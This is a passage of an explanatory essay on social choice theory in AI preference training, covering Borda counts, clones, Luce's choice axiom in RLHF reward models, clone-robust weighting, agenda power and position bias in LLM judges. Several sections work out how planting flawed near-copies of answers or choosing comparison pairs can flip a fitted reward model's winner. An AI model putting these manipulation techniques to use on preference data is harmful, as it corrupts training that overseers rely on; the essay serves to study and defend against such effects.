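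Whether the weaker condition still prevents spoilers depends on how "spoiler" is defined. Maskin says that an option spoils the election for blue if blue beats red when everyone ranks that option last, but loses to red once some voters move it to the top. No voter ranks green first, so green isn't a spoiler by this definition, even though blue would win without it. This won't reassure someone who cares about the removal condition. The theorem makes a strong case for Borda among rules that rank a fixed list of options, but it doesn't address how the list was chosen.

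### When someone planted green

Suppose that an interested party wants red to win and gets to add one option. An effective choice is a slightly worse version of red. Red's supporters will put it just below red and above blue, while blue's supporters will put it last. These are exactly the ballots in the example, but the utilities behind them could be as follows:

| Option | Each red supporter (2) | Each blue supporter (3) | Average |
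|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Green | 9.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Blue | 9 | 10 | **9.6** |

Red's supporters barely care whether red or blue wins, while blue's supporters care a great deal. The Borda count still elects red, even though a majority prefers blue and blue has the higher average utility. Green's position between red and blue carries some information, but only that green resembles red. Red and green are neighbors on every ballot, which makes them clones in the technical sense. Planting a second such option would raise red's lead from one point to three.

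Maskin anticipates part of this problem. He argues that a group usually adopts its voting rule before it knows which options will come up, when no option looks different from any other. That is a fair reply when options arrive for reasons unrelated to the result, because some will make the gap between two others look too wide and some too narrow, with no reason for the errors to favor one side. But someone who plants an option knows the rule and picks the option because of where voters will rank it, so the errors all help the same side.

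This can happen without anyone intending it. When the list consists of a chatbot's own samples, labelers will often rank weaker variants of its most common answer just below that answer, and those variants have the same effect as green. The argument for Borda is therefore good for some lists of answers and poor for others, even though the ballots look identical. Pairwise majority would elect blue in both cases, which is the better result when the option was planted and the worse one when the utilities are independent random numbers.

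### The red bus and the blue bus

The trouble so far comes from merging several people's rankings. Luce's independence can cause trouble at an earlier stage, when a developer uses it to interpret people's choices. It is equivalent to giving each option *i* a positive strength *v* and assuming that the chance of choosing it from a set *S* is its share of the total:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

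The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case, where *v* is e^r. Language models use the same formula, called softmax, to turn scores into probabilities.

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces the standard counterexample back to economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. In the version that transport economists use, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Bus riders don't care about the color, so they split evenly between the two buses. Luce's independence requires the red bus and the car to stay equally popular, which is possible only if each of the three options gets a third of the commuters.

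| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, by Luce's formula | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, more plausibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Repainting some of the buses should not lead a third of drivers to give up their cars. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model, elimination by aspects, that avoids predicting that it would. The chooser picks a feature, discards the options without it, and repeats. Similar options share most of their features, so they compete mainly with each other.

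Luce's formula can fail for the town even if it holds for every commuter. If half of them always drive and the other half pick a bus at random, each person obeys the formula, with a strength of zero (or nearly zero) for whatever they never choose. The formula fails for the town because it lumps together people who want different things.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether Jev behaves as Luce's formula predicts. Jev is a hosted AI model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. The researchers gave it the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. On 547 texts where both original labels were in contention, the correct label's average probability fell from 65.6 to 64.0 percent, whereas Luce's formula predicts a fall to about 49.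 The paraphrase received 12.4 percent, mostly from the wrong label, as a new blue bus takes passengers mostly from a red one. Elimination by aspects predicts that the paraphrase would take half of the wrong label's share, but it got only about a third.

This violation of Luce's independence is an advantage. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, which scores each label separately and therefore comes close to Luce's formula. With Kev-4B, the paraphrase did take probability from the correct label. When they raised the number of labels from 2 to 255 by adding mostly unrelated ones, accuracy on contested texts fell from 75 to 58 percent for Kev-4B and from 73 to 63 percent for Jev, although the two models may differ in other ways that matter. But Jev's other violations are harder to justify. Adding a label from an unrelated field changed the odds between the two original labels by more than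 random variation between calls could explain, even though the new label received at most 0.1 percent of the probability.

### How the wrong answer can get the higher reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that Luce's independence can lead RLHF to reward answers that people like less. Their model has two types of labeler who want different kinds of answer. Standard reward fitting works in this model when each query shows two answers, but it can fail when a query shows three or more.

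In one of their examples, labelers choose three answers 30, 30 and 40 percent of the time. Such numbers can arise when 60 percent of labelers want a brief answer, 40 percent want a detailed one, and a query shows two brief answers and one detailed answer. The labelers who want brevity don't care which brief answer they get and split evenly, so each brief answer gets 30 percent of the choices and the detailed one gets 40. A reward model that assumes Luce's formula has to give the detailed answer the highest score. If labelers had compared the same answers in pairs, either brief answer would have beaten the detailed one by 60 to 40.

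| Query format | Gap in fitted scores | Detailed answer's probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Brief leads by 0.41 | 1% |
| Three answers | Detailed leads by 0.29 | 90% |

The last column assumes that the starting model produces the three answers equally often and that β is 10. The two rows have the same labelers and answers and differ only in the format of the query.

In practice the mix of answers would vary from query to query. Suppose each query shows three random samples from the chatbot, and the reward model gives all brief answers one score and all detailed answers another. The detailed answers then get the higher score if more than 80 percent of the chatbot's samples are brief. With ten samples per query, the threshold is just over 60 percent. If both kinds had equal scores, Luce's formula would predict that brief answers win in proportion to their share of the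 answers shown. When they make up 90 percent of those answers but only 60 percent of labelers choose them, the fitted model must give them a lower score to match the labelers' choices. Training on these scores could therefore teach a chatbot that already gives most people the brief answers they want to stop doing so. This can't happen with two samples per query, because any query that contains both kinds contains one of each.

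This failure differs from the one with red, green and blue, which occurs even when labelers see only pairs, and it is easier to avoid. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked several answers to each prompt, and that OpenAI converted each ranking into all of its pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe such conversion as common. It prevents the failure in the example because a full ranking shows that people who want brevity prefer both brief answers to the detailed one.

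A single favorite does not contain that information. If the developer records each pick as a win over every other answer on the screen, the detailed answer still beats each brief one by 40 wins to 30. Xu and colleagues' warning therefore applies mainly to developers who want to switch from pairs and rankings to quicker formats, such as clicking the best of several answers.

Tang and Feng recommend moving in that direction. They argue that converting labelers' feedback to pairs distorts it and discards some of it, and they train chatbots directly on the best answer, or the best few, from a larger set. One version of their method uses Luce's formula, and another uses a Mallows model, which assumes that people's rankings scatter around one central ranking. On three open language models, the method did better than competing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests of chatbot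 quality. So training with Luce's formula on larger sets does not ruin a chatbot's overall quality. But these tests wouldn't show whether a majority's preferred kind of answer had fared worse because it came in several versions.

Another approach replaces Luce's formula with a model that allows for different tastes. *MixDPO* (2026) uses a mixed logit, in which each person follows Luce's formula but the weights behind the scores vary from person to person. A mixed logit can represent the town with drivers and bus passengers, and under mild conditions it can approximate any population whose members choose what they value most.

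Such a model still has to learn from data which answers are alike, and pairwise comparisons may not show this. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which people's utilities for different answers follow a joint normal distribution, so that someone who likes one answer may be more likely to like another. They prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can identify these correlations, but choices of the best of three can. In the bus example, every pair splits evenly, as it would if the three options had nothing in common. We can tell that the buses are substitutes only when commuters choose among all three and split 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. A better model therefore needs the same three-way choices that mislead a reward model built on Luce's formula.

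## Clones: copying an option to change the result

A copy can help or harm the original, depending on how the votes are counted. Adding green helped red under the Borda count, but adding a second brief answer hurt brevity under Luce's formula.

### Vote splitting and teaming

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with an election that Tideman manipulated at age 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

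Tideman calls two or more options *clones* if no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with any of them. A rule is *independent of clones* if deleting one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, if it doesn't, which outside option wins. The definition of clones depends only on how voters rank the options, so two very different options on a short list can be clones because no other option falls between them.

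Plurality voting fails the test because clones split the vote. The Borda count would have defeated the young Tideman's plan. With three candidates and 36 voters, there are 108 points. His 13 first places give him 26 points, and the other 82 go to the two girls, so at least one of them must beat him.

Borda fails the test for a different reason, which is that a copy can help the original win. This effect, often called *teaming*, is how green helped red. If every voter ranks a copy of R just below R, then R gains one point on its rival B for every voter who prefers R to B. A manipulator would therefore copy the rival option under plurality and their own option under Borda.

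### Cloning as a campaign strategy

*Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) studies copying from the manipulator's side. In one example, an electronics website asks each visitor to vote for two favorite cameras. Sixty percent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. Nikon is on everyone's ballot and wins. If the list has two similar Sony models, the Sony fans vote for both, and a Sony wins with 60 percent.

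Elkind and colleagues point out that a campaign manager can predict that voters will rank a clone next to the original, but would need polls to learn where they rank other new candidates. People who closely resemble an existing candidate are hard to recruit, so they also consider software agents that vote on a joint plan. Such agents could easily propose minor variations of the plan they favor. A language model can likewise produce minor variations of an answer with very little computation.

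Copying can make an option win under Borda unless some other option beats it on every ballot. The proof assumes that voters rank the copies in the order the manipulator would like. If each copy costs the same, the cheapest successful plan is easy to calculate. If costs differ, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. That difficulty does little to protect a chatbot's training data, because one paraphrase costs about as much as another.

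The calculation is easy with two original options. Let a share *p* of voters prefer B to R, and let everyone rank *k* copies just below R. Each voter who prefers R gives it *k* + 1 points, and each voter who prefers B gives R *k* points. B gets *k* + 1 points from each of its supporters and none from the others. Per voter, the scores are

$$\text{R: } k+(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } p(k+1)$$

R is ahead when

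$$k > \frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

One copy is enough to defeat a 60 percent majority, as in the red, green and blue example, and nine copies are enough to defeat a 90 percent majority.

These numbers depend on voters agreeing that the copies are worse than R. If voters are indifferent between R and its copies, R gets only half a point per voter from each copy, while B gets *p*, which is more than half, so no number of copies is enough. For cases in between, let *q* be the share of voters who prefer R to any given copy, and suppose the copies do as well against B as R does. R can overtake B only if *q* is greater than *p*, and it does so when *k* is greater than (2*p* − 1)/(*q* − *p*).

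| Majority for B over R | Copies needed if all voters prefer R to each copy | If 80% do | If voters are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| 75% | 3 | 11 | Impossible |
| 90% | 9 | Impossible | Impossible |

A good paraphrase therefore works poorly for this kind of manipulation, and a copy with a visible flaw, such as a spelling mistake or a clumsy last sentence, works much better.

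A manipulator can sometimes make an option win by copying a different one. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank four options *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* and a fourth voter ranks them *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. Option *a* wins with 9 points to 8 for *c*. Replacing *b* with three copies gives *c* 16 points and *a* 15, regardless of how the voters order the copies. This works because *b* was just below *c* on every ballot. Copying *c* would be unreliable, since voters who order the copies at random spread the extra points among them.

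### How exact copies decide between two other options

Copies that voters cannot tell apart are not harmless either. They cannot lift their own original past an option that beats it, but they can change the order of two other options. Suppose that labelers compare three answers with these results:

| Contest | Share for the first answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 55% |
| B against C | 70% |

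Adding up win rates gives A a Borda score of 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 and B a score of 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10. If an exact copy of C is added, A wins 55 percent of its comparisons with the copy and B wins 70 percent. A's score rises to 1.70 and B's to 1.80, which puts B ahead.

C had no chance of winning, and its copy adds no information about anyone's preferences. But B's advantage comes from beating C by a wide margin, and the copy makes that margin count twice. If a fitted reward model can score each answer freely, adding the copy turns A's lead of about 0.07 points over B into a lead of 0.10 for B. When β, the strength of training, is 50 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, A gets 97 percent of their joint probability without the copy, while B gets 99 percent with it.

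This result doesn't require a cycle or inconsistent labelers. A is the Condorcet winner, and 20 people with ordinary rankings can produce these percentages: nine rank the answers A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; three rank them B, C, A; three rank them C, A, B; and three rank them C, B, A.

Someone who wants B to win could exploit this by submitting more versions of C. This is hard to detect because the manipulator leaves B unchanged and doesn't help C.

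### Why generated answers come in near-clones

Chatbot training produces copies even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result, because a language model's samples cluster around a few kinds of answer. Two samples may give the same explanation in a different order, or differ only in length. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge exact duplicates before training, but that near-clones are harder to handle and may matter more as models write more fluent paraphrases.

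The example with A, B and C shows what this does to the fit. Let the letters now stand for kinds of answer, and let the developer draw pairs at random from the chatbot's samples. If *c* is the share of samples that are versions of C, A's average win rate minus B's is

$$0.10 - 0.25c$$

So B ranks above A whenever more than 40 percent of the samples are versions of C, whatever the shares of A and B. Two developers who hire the same labelers but start from different language models could reach opposite conclusions about A and B. The conclusion could also change between rounds of training. If training makes C rare and the developer then collects new comparisons from the trained chatbot, A ranks above B again.

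### A definition for near-clones

Tideman's definition requires complete ballots, which developers don't have. Under it, two paraphrases also stop counting as clones if a single labeler ranks another answer between them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses distance instead of adjacent positions on ballots. It represents each answer as a point, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Answers are near-clones if their points are very close together.

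A method of fitting rewards is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε with the following property. Take any set of answers, and add a new answer *x′* within ε of an existing answer *x*. If *r* and *r′* are the scores before and after, then

$$|r'(x)-r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z)-r(z)| \le \delta \text{ for every old answer } z$$

The near-clone gets almost the same score as the original, and no existing score changes by more than δ. This is stricter than Tideman's criterion in one respect, since it limits the change in every score and doesn't only protect the winner. That is necessary for reward models because training uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

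Procaccia and colleagues require this stability only when the recorded comparisons match the true shares in the population. With few comparisons, a near-clone adds useful new data, so the scores should change. Meeting the definition also isn't enough to make a method good, since a method that gave every answer a score of zero would satisfy it.

Standard fitting fails the definition. The proof uses three groups of labelers whose combined preferences form a cycle:

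| Share of labelers | Usual ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 30% | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| 30% | *b*, *c*, *a* |

Each labeler follows a Bradley-Terry model and, given two answers that are adjacent in their ranking, picks the better one 91 percent of the time. Across all labelers, *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* 64 percent of the time each, while *c* beats *a* 55 percent of the time. If an answer's contest with itself counts as half a win, the Borda scores are 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*. Adding an exact copy of *c* changes the winner from *a* to *b*, with scores of 2.04 for *a*, 2.14 for *b* and 1.91 for each version of *c*.

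The fitted scores follow the Borda order, so *a* and *b* swap places when *c* is copied. At least one of their scores therefore moves by a fixed amount, even though the distance between *c* and its copy is zero. If the tolerance is smaller than that amount, no choice of ε keeps both score changes within it.

### Weighting answers by the space they cover

A developer can pool the data for exact copies before fitting. This works badly for near-clones because it needs a similarity cutoff, and a slight difference in similarity would then decide whether two answers count as one or two. Tideman raised a similar objection in 1987 to rules that search the ballots for clones and remove them. A tiny change in the votes can break up a group of clones and abruptly change the result.

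Procaccia and colleagues avoid a cutoff by giving each answer a weight that changes gradually. They assign every point in the space of possible answers to the nearest answer in the dataset. The points assigned to an answer form its Voronoi cell, and the answer's weight is the cell's share of the space. When they fit the reward model, they weight each comparison by the product of the two answers' weights. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating an answer with a larger cell counts for more.

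Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. They then add a near-clone of the third answer, a tenth of a side away from it:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-clone | – | 0.395 |

The near-clone lies between the original and the rest of the square, so it takes over nearly all of the original's cell. This doesn't lower the original's score, because an answer's weight only affects how much it counts as an opponent. The effect on the other answers depends on the pair's combined weight, which rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. The rise shrinks towards zero as the two points move closer together. In the earlier example, A stays ahead of B if C and its copy share a single weight.

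Procaccia and colleagues prove that weighted fitting is robust to approximate clones, provided that each labeler's values change only gradually across the embedding. Under this assumption, labelers choose almost at random between two nearly identical answers. This excludes the most effective kind of teaming, in which the copy is close to the original in the embedding but everyone recognizes it as worse.

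Weighting does limit the damage in that case. Suppose that B has half of the total weight, that R and its *k* copies share the other half equally, and that everyone prefers R to the copies. R then overtakes B when

$$p < \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+1)}$$

With weights, one flawed copy can still overturn a 60 percent majority. But no number of copies can overturn a majority of 75 percent or more, whereas nine were enough to overturn a 90 percent majority without weights.

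### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues ran a case study with the prompt "Describe Paris" to see whether near-clones matter for text. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeler, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The researchers built two datasets of comparisons, one with added near-clones and one without. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in practice.

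The researchers trained neural networks on the descriptions' embeddings, using standard fitting and weighted fitting on both datasets. With standard fitting, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but those focused on art came first in the dataset with clones. With weighted fitting, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

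The experiment shows that the failure predicted by theory can also occur in a trained network that has to generalize across texts. It does not measure how often this happens, because it used one prompt and no human labeler, and the researchers added the clones on purpose. They note that ordinary answers to this prompt may not fall so neatly into topics. They compared only reward models, so the effect on a trained chatbot is unknown. The weighted fit's stability is also not evidence that its scores match what the labelers wanted on average.

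### Who decides what counts as one option

For weighted fitting, someone has to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose that C and its near-copy recommend the same thing, one bluntly and the other gently. With the same labeler preferences, A wins if the measure compares recommendations, because the two answers count as one option, and B wins if it compares tone, because they count as two. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that weighting frees the developer from finding duplicates, but that someone must still decide which answers count as close.

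An off-the-shelf embedding is not a neutral way to settle this question. It may place two pieces of medical advice close together even though a "not" in one of them reverses its meaning, and it may place a poem far from a list with the same content. Researchers also have to choose the space of all possible answers. The Paris experiment used a cube in the embedding space, and most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to anything a person would write about Paris. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with other choices of space, which is somewhat reassuring for that dataset.

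Weighting also creates a new opportunity for manipulation, since someone who knows the measure could plant an outlier instead of a clone. An answer far from all the others has a large cell, so it counts heavily as an opponent. If C is a single outlier whose cell covers more than 40 percent of the space, B overtakes A without any copying. Under standard fitting, C would count for only a third and A would win.

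Standard fitting also relies on a measure, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. It counts each sampled answer as one option, so a kind of answer matters more when the language model produces it more often. That measure is harder to defend than most, and developers may not notice that they have chosen it. A developer who uses weights can at least try several plausible measures and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the labelers' comparisons alone do not determine the winner.

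Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda count "highly and implausibly sensitive" to minor variants and to options that are worse for everyone. He proposes a weighted version whose weights depend on the voters' preferences, so nobody has to supply an outside measure.

But votes may not reveal which options are copies. In an example from Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives*, one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. B could be a clone of either A or C. A chatbot that divided its answers equally between the distinct options would give C half of the probability if B were a clone of A, but a quarter if B were a clone of C. Identifying clones is harder in reward modeling, because each labeler sees only a few pairs. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, so that each group has more comparisons,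 but this still requires deciding which answers are similar.

### The same problem in voting among moral theories

Philosophers met this difficulty in work on moral uncertainty, where a person or an AI agent has to act without being sure which moral theory is correct. One approach multiplies the value each theory assigns to an action by the probability that the theory is true. But some theories only rank actions, and even theories that assign numerical values may lack a common unit. For such cases, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat the theories as voters and use a Borda count.

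An action's score under each theory is the number of available actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. These scores are weighted by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. Strategic voting is not a concern, because theories are not agents that could misreport their rankings. However, the result can still depend on which actions are listed.

Their example is a version of the trolley problem, which they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie. A train is heading towards five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of the train to stop it. Her beliefs are as follows:

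| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Switch, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Nothing first, switch and push equal |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Nothing, switch, push |

Flipping the switch to save the five people wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. But suppose the switch can go left or right, with the same effect. If Sophie counts these as two actions, doing nothing rises to 60 points, while each way of flipping the switch stays at 50. Doing nothing now wins because Sophie has described the same choice more finely.

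MacAskill and colleagues answer that actions need sizes as well as positions in a ranking. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill contrasts drinking tea tomorrow with drinking it with the left hand at 3 p.m., which takes up a much smaller part of the space of possible actions. An action's Borda score then uses the total size of the actions below and above it instead of their number. If doing nothing, flipping and pushing each have size one third, the two ways of flipping share a third between them, and flipping wins however often Sophie subdivides it:

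| Action | One way to flip | Two ways, each counted fully | Two ways, with sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | **60** | 13.3 |
| Flip the switch | **50** | 50 | **16.7** |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

This solution is almost the same as weighted fitting, with sizes in place of Voronoi cells, and it has the same weakness. The result no longer depends on how Sophie subdivides an action, but it still depends on the sizes she starts with. With the credences above, flipping the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man takes up more than two sevenths of the space. None of the three theories ranks pushing the man first, yet the size of that action decides between the other two, just as the share of C decided between A and B. Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep the rule from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation.

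MacAskill and colleagues also consider scoring an action against every conceivable action, not just the available ones. They tentatively reject this because nobody could say where an action ranks on such a long list. Weighted fitting estimates something close to this score for chatbot answers, which is possible because the developer has already chosen the space of answers and the distances within it.

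## Who decides what is compared, and in what order

Whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result without cloning any of them. Political scientists use the term *agenda power* for the ability to change a group's decision by controlling what it votes on, without changing the voters' preferences or the counting rule. It covers choosing the options, the pairs that voters compare, and the order of the comparisons.

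### The option that enters last

The earlier voting cycle shows the effect of order. Three labelers rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose they vote on two answers first, then vote between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | **C** |
| B against C | B | B against A | **A** |
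| C against A | C | C against B | **B** |

The answer that enters last always wins, by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order can pick any of the three. This depends on the cycle, because a Condorcet winner beats every other answer head-to-head and so wins in any order, as C does in the 21-ballot example.

In Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976), the options are points in a space, such as combinations of spending on schools and roads, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. With one dimension, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner, but with two or more there is usually none. McKelvey proved that when there is none, an agenda setter can choose a series of majority votes that leads from any starting point to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting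 point.

To exploit this, the agenda setter has to know the voters' ideal points, be free to propose anything, and face voters who don't look ahead. Committee members often do look ahead. A language model that judges one pair of answers at a time doesn't, because it isn't told which comparison comes next.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested agenda power on people in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They had earlier designed the agenda their flying club used to choose a fleet of aircraft, and the club chose the kind of fleet Plott and Levine wanted. In the laboratory, they controlled participants' preferences by paying each person an amount that depended on the option the group chose. Each vote split the remaining options into two sets, and the set with more votes survived. Groups with the same preferences made different choices under different agendas, usually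 the choices the agendas were designed to produce.

Plott and Levine assume that, when people vote between sets of options, some choose the set containing their favorite, some vote against the set containing their least favorite, and some choose the set with the highest average value. In such a vote, even a Condorcet winner can lose if it is grouped with unpopular options. This can happen without a cycle in majority preferences, so agendas that group options are a broader threat than successive votes on single options.

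### Cycles and position bias in model judges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to judge answers. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) proposes doing this as a tournament. Each round pairs answers at random, the model scores both answers in each pair, and the winners advance. An answer's final score is the average of its scores from all rounds, so the method depends less on the draw than a tournament in which only the champion counts.

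When only the champion of a knockout tournament counts, the draw can decide who wins. In a four-player example from *Negative Dependence in Knockout Tournaments* (2025), player 2 beats players 3 and 4, and player 3 beats player 4. Player 1 beats player 2 but loses to the others. Player 2 wins the tournament unless the draw pairs players 1 and 2 in the first round, in which case player 3 wins. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (2026) studies the general problem of finding a draw that makes a chosen player win. This is computationally hard for large tournaments, but a knockout with eight answers has only 315 draws, few enough to try them all.

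Whether a model judge is open to such manipulation depends first on how often its verdicts form cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed cycles on 21 to 23 percent, barely below the 25 percent expected by chance. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would reach that rate because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

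With three answers, the order of successive votes matters exactly when there is a cycle. The order would therefore have decided the winner on roughly one instruction in 12 to 25 with the better judge. But when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions in the test, they found no cycle among 20 chatbots. So order matters more when choosing the best answer to one prompt than when ranking whole models.

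Both judges are now old, and better models seem to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that letting a judge reason step by step before comparing two answers made it more accurate but produced more cycles.

Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt, is much more common than cycles in recent measurements. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of news summaries of similar length, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. They usually favored the summary printed next to the article.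 Among sets of three summaries for which a judge gave the same verdicts in both orders, at most 1.7 percent contained a cycle. But in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 sets met that condition, so this low rate describes the easy comparisons.

Other tests find effects of similar size:

| Source | Material | Effect of swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMAdBench* | Advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges | Inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, 24% for the best judge |
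| *MEDit-Bench* | Videos edited by people or by AI | Human editors' win rate falls from 56% to 20% |
| *BayesJudge* | News summaries, three judges | Strong bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

In *MEDit-Bench*, repeated runs with the same order agreed 83 to 87 percent of the time, so a developer who only repeats the comparison in that order could mistake order bias for a reliable result.

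Position bias can make the order of comparisons matter even when the judge's underlying preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a judge picks the second of two equally good answers 75 percent of the time, and a program shows the current winner first and the new challenger second. The last of eight equally good answers then wins 75 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. Judging each pair in both orders removes much of this advantage. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion before deciding, which together cut inconsistent verdicts by 44 to 65 percent.

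Inconsistency matters more when the options are people. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare pairs of homeless households applying for housing, and pairs of patients waiting in an emergency department. The share of triples with a cycle stayed about the same as the list grew. If the models' errors had followed a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, cycles would have become rare, because most pairs would have been far apart and easy to judge. Some of these cycles may come from position bias, because the researchers randomized the order within each pair but did not have the models judge every pair in both orders.

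The rankings nevertheless became more stable from run to run as the number of comparisons grew. The model with the fewest cycles never produced the most stable rankings. A stable ranking can therefore come from contradictory verdicts, and someone's place in the queue may depend on how the software resolves them.

Order can matter even after all the verdicts have been collected. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that Elo ratings, which come from chess and are updated after each game, depend on the order in which a program processes the games. If two models start with equal ratings and each beats the other once, the one whose win is processed last ends up about three points ahead under a common setting. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once removes the effect of order, but the fit still depends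 on which pairs the data contain.

### Choosing the pairs

Halpern and colleagues write an answer's Borda score as its expected win rate against a randomly drawn opponent:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\left[P(y \succ z)\right] = \sum_{z} \mu(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

Here μ(z) is the probability of drawing *z* for a comparison, and comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie. The labelers determine P, but the developer sets μ and can change the ranking through it, for example by adding copies of an answer to raise its share of the draws.

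In the 21-ballot example, B's score minus C's is

$$\frac{\mu(D)}{3} - \frac{\mu(B)+\mu(C)}{42}$$

C leads only if the developer draws D less than one fourteenth as often as B and C together. A developer who drops obviously poor answers before labeling would make C the winner, and one who keeps them would make B the winner. A developer could have a sensible reason for either choice without having an opinion about B and C.

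Many automatic tests compare every model with one fixed baseline, an extreme choice of pairs. If the four answers were models and D were the baseline, B would have the highest win rate. With B as the baseline, C would come first. With A as the baseline, B, C and D would tie with a win rate of 62 percent, although all 21 labelers prefer B to D.

Xu and colleagues found that a model judge's rankings also changed with the baseline. When they compared every pair of models and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, the ranking agreed better with one based on human votes. The rank correlation rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent by one measure and from 82.1 to 86.3 percent by another. These gains are modest and required many more comparisons, so a fixed baseline may be adequate for a rough ranking but not for separating closely matched models.

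When preferences form a cycle, a developer can decide the winner by leaving out a single pair, just as a chair can by choosing the order of votes. If the three labelers in the earlier cycle compare every pair equally often, the answers get equal scores. If they never compare C with A, the fitted scores put A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 points above C. A then leads C by 1.39 points, although two thirds of labelers prefer C to A. Leaving out one of the other two pairs makes B or C the winner instead.

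### How much the choice of pairs can cost

A change of winner is harmless if the new winner is almost as good as the old one. Social choice theorists measure the potential harm by a rule's *distortion*, which compares the best achievable average utility with the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility achieved}}$$

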